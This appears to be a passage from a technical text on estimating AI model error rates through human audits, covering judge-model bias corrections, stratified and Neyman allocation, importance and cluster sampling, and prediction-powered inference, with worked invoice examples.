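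Real checkers are at least this uneven. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested programs that compare mathematical answers with a reference. One program wrongly rejected 50% of equivalent answers in one category and 19% in the fractions category. A published error rate for such a program therefore applies only to the mix of answers it was measured on.

An auditor also cannot safely reuse a checker's error rates, measured on one AI model, for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on a set of biology questions, but the verdicts of a third model, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with the same d and f for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. Mistral could distinguish Qwen's right answers from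 its wrong ones moderately well (d − f was 0.38), but could hardly do so for Gemma's (0.09).

With separate labels for each model, a refined form of prediction-powered inference put Gemma 14.9 points ahead. The direction is right, but the interval, from 5.9 to 23.7, still excludes the true difference. Fiedler concludes that evaluators with such a poor checker should weaken their claims instead of looking for a better formula. Kim and colleagues likewise advise measuring errors separately for each pair of model and checker.

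*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for when labels are scarce. It estimates the failure rate and the checker's error rates together, restricting the error rates to a range that the human labels make plausible. This adds a little bias but reduces variance. The mean squared error was up to 9% lower than with comparable methods. Allowing different error rates at different levels of checker confidence lowered it by up to 30% relative to the strongest alternative, which is further evidence that a single pair of error rates is too simple.

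All these methods treat the human labels as true. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if people also miss errors, d and f measure agreement with people instead of accuracy. It also gives a correction for known human error rates, but this assumes that human and checker mistakes are independent given the right answer. That assumption could easily fail on an invoice whose tax line looks like a total, because it could mislead both the person and the checker.

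### Errors among the agreed cases

Many companies save money by sending people only the outputs on which automated systems disagree, so the reviewers never see the errors that the systems share. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) measured how much error this practice can hide.

The researchers had generated 12,726 artificial product listings, each with a claim about one attribute, such as colour, and a label from the generating system indicating whether the text supported the claim. To check the labels, they took a majority vote across 21 combinations of model and prompt from seven model families. The vote matched the original label in 88.9% of cases, and they accepted those labels without review. An expert reviewed the other 1,416 cases and found 946 wrong labels. This gives an error rate of 7.4% if all the labels accepted without review are counted as correct.

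An expert then checked a random sample of agreed cases. None of the 100 with unanimous votes was wrong, but 12 of the 300 with split votes were. Split votes made up 59.2% of agreed cases, so the error rate among all agreed cases was about 0.592 × 4.0%, or 2.4%. The overall rate is

0.889 × 2.4% + 0.111 × 66.8% = 9.5%.

More than a fifth of the wrong labels were therefore in the part of the data that nobody had planned to review.

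The size of the adjustment is uncertain. A second annotator, who could not see the first one's decisions, overturned only 5 of the 300 split votes, which would make the overall rate 8.3%. Errors in the unanimous cases could add up to 1.1 points, because these cases are 36% of the dataset and, by the rule of three, finding 0 errors in 100 of them is compatible with an error rate of up to 3%. Scarinci and colleagues' interval for the reviewed labels accounts only for chance variation in the split votes.

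The 21 voters' errors had an average correlation of 0.36. The formula for the effective sample size of a cluster therefore gives 21/(1 + 20 × 0.36), or about 2.6 independent votes. Using different model families raised accuracy more than using different prompts did. Three families with one prompt each were right in 91.8% of cases, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts.

The same check would work for the invoices. Suppose the company runs a second model on every invoice and has staff review the 4% on which the two disagree. Staff find the first model wrong on half of those, which suggests an error rate of 2%. If both models also misread the tax line in the same way on another 3% of invoices, the true rate is 5%. In a random sample of 500 invoices on which the models agree, a reviewer would find about 16 errors. Adding these to the estimate would give the true rate with a standard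 error of about 0.75 percentage points.

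## Stratified and cluster sampling of model outputs

Sending reviewers only the outputs on which two models disagree saves work but biases the estimate. Stratified and cluster sampling also concentrate reviewers' effort, but they avoid this bias because every output keeps a known chance of selection and the auditor weights the results to match. Stratified sampling usually makes the estimate more precise. Cluster sampling gives less precision per output, but it can save enough time to be worth the lower precision.

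### Proportional and Neyman allocation

To stratify the invoice audit, the auditor lists the month's outputs and sorts them into groups by something visible before checking, such as the layout. The auditor then draws a random sample within every group and calculates each group's error rate. The overall estimate is

sum over strata of w_h × (errors found in stratum h / checks in stratum h),

where w_h is the stratum's share of the traffic. Sorting costs almost nothing if the company's log records the layout. If someone has to open each invoice to see it, sorting may cost more than it saves.

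*Proportional allocation* divides 1,000 checks in the same ratio as the traffic, so 100 go to difficult layouts and 900 to the rest. This is not the most precise division. One more check in a stratum that already has n_h lowers the variance of the estimate by

w_h²θ_h(1 − θ_h) / [n_h(n_h + 1)],

where θ_h is the stratum's error rate. Starting from the proportional sample, one more difficult invoice lowers the variance about 24 times as much as one more easy invoice. The auditor should therefore move checks to the difficult layouts until the two reductions are equal. The result is *Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who described it in 1934. Each stratum receives checks in proportion to its size times its standard deviation:

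n_h ∝ w_h√(θ_h(1 − θ_h)).

For the invoices, the two products are 0.10 × 0.492 = 0.049 and 0.90 × 0.099 = 0.090, so about 35% of the checks go to the difficult tenth.

| Plan | Difficult invoices | Easy invoices | Standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | about 100 | about 900 | 0.69 points | 1,000 |
| Proportional allocation | 100 | 900 | 0.58 points | 1,435 |
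| Neyman allocation | 355 | 645 | 0.44 points | 2,468 |

The Neyman sample contains about 152 errors, so its unweighted average would put the error rate at 15% instead of the true 5%. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of traffic corrects this. A proportional sample needs no weights because every output had the same chance of selection.

Some outputs also take longer to check. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) gives a version of the rule that divides each stratum's product by the square root of the time a check takes there. If a difficult invoice takes four times as long to check as an easy one, the difficult group's share of the checks falls from 35% to 22%.

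Neyman allocation makes a large difference only when some strata have error rates close to 0% or 100%. A stratum with a 20% error rate has a standard deviation of 0.40 and one with a 50% error rate has 0.50, so the number of outputs sampled from each should be nearly proportional to its size.

### When the strata are guessed badly

The auditor also has to recognise the difficult invoices before checking them. Suppose a rule flags a tenth of all invoices as difficult, and the auditor uses 355 of the 1,000 checks on those.

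| Flagged invoices that really are difficult | Standard error, proportional | Standard error, 355 checks on flagged invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.58 points | 0.44 points |
| 50% | 0.67 points | 0.66 points |
| 10% (no better than chance) | 0.69 points | 0.78 points |

All six estimates are right on average because the weights depend on how many invoices the rule flags, not on how difficult those invoices are. But oversampling with a useless rule gives a less precise estimate than not stratifying, while proportional allocation with the same rule doesn't reduce precision.

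An auditor who sorts the invoices correctly can still misjudge how the groups' error rates differ. A natural approach is to check a small pilot sample first, such as ten invoices from each group. In about 90% of such pilots, the ten easy invoices contain no errors, so that group's estimated standard deviation is zero. Neyman's formula then allocates all 980 remaining checks to the difficult group. The final estimate is about 4.1%, with a calculated standard error of 0.16 points, so the 95% interval ends well below the true rate of 5%.

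One safeguard is to calculate each group's rate as if its pilot had included one more error and one more correct output. A pilot of ten invoices with no errors then gives an estimated error rate of 1/12. If the pilot for difficult layouts contained four errors, the rule assigns about 165 checks to those layouts, and the standard error is 0.49 points, which is still lower than with proportional allocation.

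For experiments that compare two groups, *When and How to Pilot* (2026) proves that no finite pilot limits the worst-case risk of the unprotected rule, since there is always some chance that exactly one group shows no variation. Morikawa and colleagues measured the effect on real data. They sorted a text classifier's predictions on a public collection of online comments into five groups by the classifier's confidence. The error rate ranged from 31.2% in the least confident group to 2.1% in the most confident. The table shows the mean squared error of each method, divided by that of Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations.

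| How the auditor divides the labels | 100 labels | 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers from each group | 1.01 | 1.21 |
| Small pilot, then Neyman's formula | 1.32 | 15.73 |
| Re-estimate after every label | 1.79 | 33.60 |
| TS-Neyman | 0.90 | 1.08 |

The pilot methods fall further behind as the budget grows, because a group that looked free of errors at the start receives few or none of the extra labels. TS-Neyman avoids this by replacing each estimated variance with a random draw from the values that are plausible given the labels so far. The draw for a group with few labels is sometimes high, so the group is checked again. The method needs each label before it can choose the next output, which is inconvenient when reviewers work in batches.

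Sampling equal numbers from each stratum did surprisingly well. Knowing the true standard deviations would have reduced the mean squared error by at most 17%, while estimating them from a small pilot multiplied it by up to 16. An auditor without good earlier data should therefore start with proportional allocation.

### Drawing likely errors more often

Stratification treats all the outputs in a group alike. *Importance sampling* gives each output its own chance of selection, usually higher where the model seems less certain, and then divides each sampled result by that chance. The earlier experiment with arithmetic templates used this method.

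Sampling outputs more often when the model is uncertain about them works well if that uncertainty predicts its errors. If it does not, the auditor occasionally finds an error on an output that had a very small chance of selection. In a sample of 100, one error on an output with a tenth of the usual chance of selection adds ten percentage points to the estimated error rate.

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines the two designs for classifiers already in use. The auditor divides the outputs into strata, checks a number from each in proportion to its size, and draws uncertain outputs more often within each stratum. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro chose proportional allocation because estimating the variances for Neyman's formula would require many labels. They simulated repeated audits on six datasets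 with known correct answers. For four of these, the table gives each design's efficiency, which is the mean squared error of a simple random sample divided by that of the design.

| Dataset | Classifier's error rate | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (images of handwritten digits) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
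| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Proprietary data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Proprietary data | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

On MNIST, 100 labels from the combined design were as informative as about 900 random ones. The gains were largest where errors were rarest, since a random sample of 100 outputs from a model with a 1% error rate contains about one error. The combined design also protected the breast cancer audit from a misleading uncertainty score. On a smaller set of digits with 80 labels, however, importance sampling alone was more efficient than the combined design (3.44 against 2.20).

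These figures probably overstate what a first audit would gain. They come from selected settings in a larger grid, and how strongly the sampling favored uncertain outputs differed between datasets. An auditor must choose that setting before seeing any labels. The tests also used conventional classifiers, which attach a probability to every prediction. An auditor of a language model's free-form answers needs a substitute for that probability, such as a score from a second model.

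### A few human labels and many automatic scores

A second model can score every output cheaply, and the auditor can use those scores to choose which outputs people check or to adjust the estimate afterwards. Prediction-powered inference adjusts the estimate by correcting the average score by the average difference between human labels and scores on the labelled outputs.

Suppose an automatic checker flags 90% of wrong invoice outputs and 2% of right ones, which comes to 6.4% of the month's traffic. In a random sample that people also label, the true error rate is on average 1.4 points below the share flagged, so the estimate for the month is 6.4% − 1.4% = 5%. The human labels are needed only to measure the checker's mistakes. The difference between an output's label and its flag has a variance of 0.024, about half the labels' variance of 0.0475, so 500 human labels combined with the checker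 give about the same precision as 1,000 without it.

In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) sort the outputs into ten strata by automatic score and apply this adjustment separately within each one. They multiply the scores in a stratum by a factor that depends on how closely those scores follow the human labels, so the checker has less influence where it is less reliable. The method can also assign more human labels to strata where the checker's confidence is low. On Seahorse, a collection of rated document summaries, 300 human ratings combined with automatic scores gave about as narrow a confidence interval as 600 human ratings alone.

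That comparison combines the benefits of better sampling and of adjusting the estimate. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) separated the two. They used three collections of human preferences between model responses, and AttributedQA, in which people had judged whether the cited evidence supported answers from 19 systems. Every item already had a human label, so the researchers could hide the labels, let each method request a quarter of them, and compare its estimate with the average over the full set.

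Most of the benefit came from stratifying the sample. Sorting the items into ten groups by score and sampling each in proportion to its size reduced the mean squared error by 7% to 38% in the eight preference comparisons and by 66% for one AttributedQA system. The best possible linear adjustment within each group then reduced it by only another 1.0% to 5.3%. Without the sorting, adjustment reduced the error by up to 38% in the preference comparisons. The two methods therefore use largely the same information, and an auditor who has already used the scores to choose the sample gains little by using them again to adjust the estimate.

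Unequal allocation had much less predictable effects. Liu and colleagues gave more labels to groups where the automatic scores implied more varied human verdicts. This lowered the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, but the change ranged from a 49.5% decrease to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the checker gave every answer in its top group a probability of being supported close to 1, so the rule reduced that group's labels from 25 to five, even though people judged only 77% of those answers to be supported. Making the checker's probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 comparisons.

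Spending a fifth of the labels on a pilot did not reliably solve this problem. When Liu and colleagues used the pilot to set the allocation, the error was higher for all 19 systems than when they used the automatic scores alone. Averaging the two allocations gave a lower error than the score-based allocation for 17 systems. But with the averaged allocation, the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value in only 88% to 94% of repetitions, partly because the pilot labels influenced how many further labels each group received. Averaging helped in only one of the eight preference comparisons.

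More precise estimates for each system do not guarantee a better choice between systems. With 250 labels per system, proportional sampling identified the best of the 19 systems in 99.1% of repetitions and score-based allocation did so in 97.2%, even though the score-based estimates were more precise for most systems.

Liu and colleagues recommend that evaluators start with proportional sampling from five to ten score groups and a weighted average of the human labels. Fewer groups are better when there are few labels. On one dataset with four kinds of task, using ten groups per task and 100 labels left 30 of the 40 groups with only two labels each, too few for a stable standard error.

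### How many outputs to check per cluster

Cluster sampling needs less preparation than stratified sampling. The auditor lists the clusters, draws some at random, lists the outputs in only those clusters, and checks a random few from each. If the chance of drawing a cluster is proportional to its traffic and the auditor checks the same number of outputs in each, the plain average is an unbiased estimate of the error rate. If every cluster has the same chance of being drawn, the auditor has to weight each cluster's error rate by its traffic, or clusters with little traffic will count too much.

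Cluster sampling saves time when each new cluster takes a lot of work to start. A reviewer may have to read a long document before judging any answer about it, or set up a test environment before checking code written for it. Suppose a reviewer checking invoices needs 20 minutes to study a new layout and 2 minutes to check each invoice that uses it.

Let C be the cost of a new cluster, c the cost of checking one output, k the number of clusters and m the number of outputs checked in each. The budget is k(C + mc), and the variance of the estimate is p(1 − p)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]/k. Replacing k with budget/(C + mc) and multiplying out gives

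variance = [p(1 − p)/budget] × [Cρ + c(1 − ρ) + mcρ + C(1 − ρ)/m].

The first two terms in the second bracket do not depend on m. The third grows with m and the fourth shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

m = √[(C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

With a cost ratio of 10 and ρ = 0.30, this is √23.3, or about five. The table compares ways to spend 3,000 minutes when suppliers use thousands of layouts.

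| Invoices per layout | Layouts | Invoices checked | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 | 136 | 1.87 points |
| 2 | 125 | 250 | 1.57 points |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 1.45 points |
| 10 | 75 | 750 | 1.54 points |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 1.79 points |
| 50 | 25 | 1,250 | 2.45 points |

The earlier plan of 20 invoices from each of 50 layouts takes the same time as the best plan and checks twice as many invoices, yet its estimate is less precise. Checking one invoice per layout is also wasteful here, because the auditor spends most of the time studying layouts. The 500 invoices in the best plan give about the same precision as 226 independent ones, but the auditor could check only 136 independent ones in the same time.

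The standard error changes little between two and ten invoices per layout, so a rough value of ρ from an earlier audit is enough for planning. If ρ were 0.15, the best number of invoices per layout would be seven or eight. When analyzing the results, the auditor should use a clustered standard error, because the ordinary formula would give the best plan a standard error of 0.97 points instead of 1.45.

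When a new prompt costs no more than another call on an old one, C is zero and the auditor should collect one output per prompt. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same result for a fixed total number of responses. Repeating calls on a few prompts is still useful because the auditor cannot measure ρ from one output per prompt.

### Following a failure to its neighbours

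Ordinary cluster sampling fixes the sampling plan in advance, but an auditor who finds an error usually wants to look nearby for more. *Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (Thompson, 1989 preprint; journal article 1990) showed how to do this without biasing the estimate. The method suits rare, clustered things, such as endangered birds or mineral deposits.

The researcher divides the study area into plots, defines each plot's neighbours in advance, and checks a random sample of plots. If a plot meets a condition, such as containing at least one bird, the researcher also checks its neighbours. The researcher does the same for each neighbour that meets the condition, and continues until no newly checked plot meets it. In Thompson's illustration, an initial sample of 10 plots out of 400 grew to 45.

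A plain average of all the checked plots would be too high, as it was with the follow-up checks on failing layouts. Thompson groups connected plots that meet the condition into a *network*. For each plot in the initial sample, the estimate uses the average of the plot's network instead of the plot's own value. A plot that does not meet the condition counts as a network of one. The researcher also checks plots at the edge of a network that do not meet the condition, but these count only if they were in the initial sample.

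For invoices, the plots could be batches. Suppose the month's 10,000 invoices form 400 batches of 25, one for each supplier and week. A batch's neighbours are the same supplier's batches in the weeks before and after. All the errors come from one supplier's faulty template, which produced 20, 10, 6 and 4 errors over four consecutive weeks, so the true error rate is 0.4%.

The auditor draws 40 batches at random. If one of them is the batch with 20 errors, the initial sample alone gives an error rate of 20/1,000, or 2%. If it is the batch with 4 errors, the rate is 0.4%. Under Thompson's method, the auditor also checks the other three batches in its network and uses the network's average of 10 errors, so the estimate is 1% whichever of the four batches the auditor drew.

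A different weighting uses each network only once and divides its total by the chance that the initial sample would hit it. PNNL's *Adaptive Cluster Sampling for Estimating a Mean*, a guide to software for environmental surveys from a US national laboratory, gives this chance for a network of x plots among N, with n₁ plots in the initial sample, as

1 − (number of ways to choose n₁ plots from N − x) / (number of ways to choose n₁ plots from N).

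An audit has a 34.5% chance of finding errors in the four batches. When it does, dividing the 40 errors by 0.345 gives an estimate of about 116 errors in 10,000 invoices, or about 1.2%. The remaining 65.5% of audits find no errors, so following up failures does not prevent misleading clean results.

Whether the method improves the estimate depends on the sampling unit. If the auditor draws single outputs and follows up each error, every member of a network is an error, so the network's average is 1, the same as the output's own score. Thompson's average therefore equals the error rate in the initial sample. The follow-up checks help the auditor find what to fix, but they don't improve the estimate. With batches, whose error counts vary, the extra checks reduce the estimate's variance.

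The auditor also cannot know in advance how many checks the search will need. *Adaptive two-stage sequential double sampling* (2018) lists this as a drawback, along with the difficulty of defining neighbourhoods. Weeks have an obvious order, but an auditor of a general-purpose model would have to decide which prompts are neighbours before seeing any errors.

### Unrecognised inputs, shared prompts and changing traffic

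All these designs depend on which groups the auditor can recognise before checking the outputs. If the groups become recognisable only after the sample is drawn, the auditor can still weight each group by its share of the traffic, which recovers most of the gain from proportional allocation. However, the auditor can no longer assign more checks to the difficult group.

If nobody has noticed that the model fails on a certain type of input, that type stays mixed in with the easy invoices. Suppose the model always fails on a kind of credit note that makes up 0.1% of the traffic. A proportional sample of 1,000 would include none of these credit notes in 37% of audits. Neyman allocation would include none in 49%, because it takes checks away from the easy group. The estimate is still right on average, but the company is less likely to learn that the problem exists. Morikawa and colleagues warn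 that optimising a single average can neglect small groups that matter for safety or fairness, and they recommend a minimum number of checks for every group.

No choice of invoices can reduce the uncertainty from testing a single prompt. With the spread between prompts assumed earlier (1 percentage point), the standard error for a claim about prompts in general is 1.15 points with proportional allocation and 1.09 with Neyman allocation. Using five prompts, each on an equal share of the Neyman sample, would reduce the standard error to 0.63 points.

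Messing compared ways of dividing a fixed number of model calls among items, prompts and repeats. Estimates from a plan that used one prompt and called the model three times on each item had 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as those from a plan that added new items until none were left, then added new prompts. At the two smallest budgets, the 95% intervals from the one-prompt plan contained the true value only 91% and 93% of the time, because they didn't account for the effect of the prompt.

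The mix of inputs can also change over time. If new customers raise the share of difficult layouts from 10% to 15%, the overall error rate rises from 5% to 7%, even though the model is the same. Stratification helps because the auditor can apply the new shares to the old group rates. This gives an updated estimate with a standard error of about 0.51 points, without any new checks. It works only for groups that were in the earlier sample, so the auditor should put inputs that fit no existing group into a separate stratum and check some of them every month.

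A model update can change the error rate in every group, so the auditor has to check new outputs. The old allocation of checks among the groups may also no longer be a good one. If the update leaves every layout with the same 5% error rate, keeping 355 of the 1,000 checks on the formerly difficult tenth gives a standard error of 0.78 percentage points, compared with 0.69 for a simple random sample.
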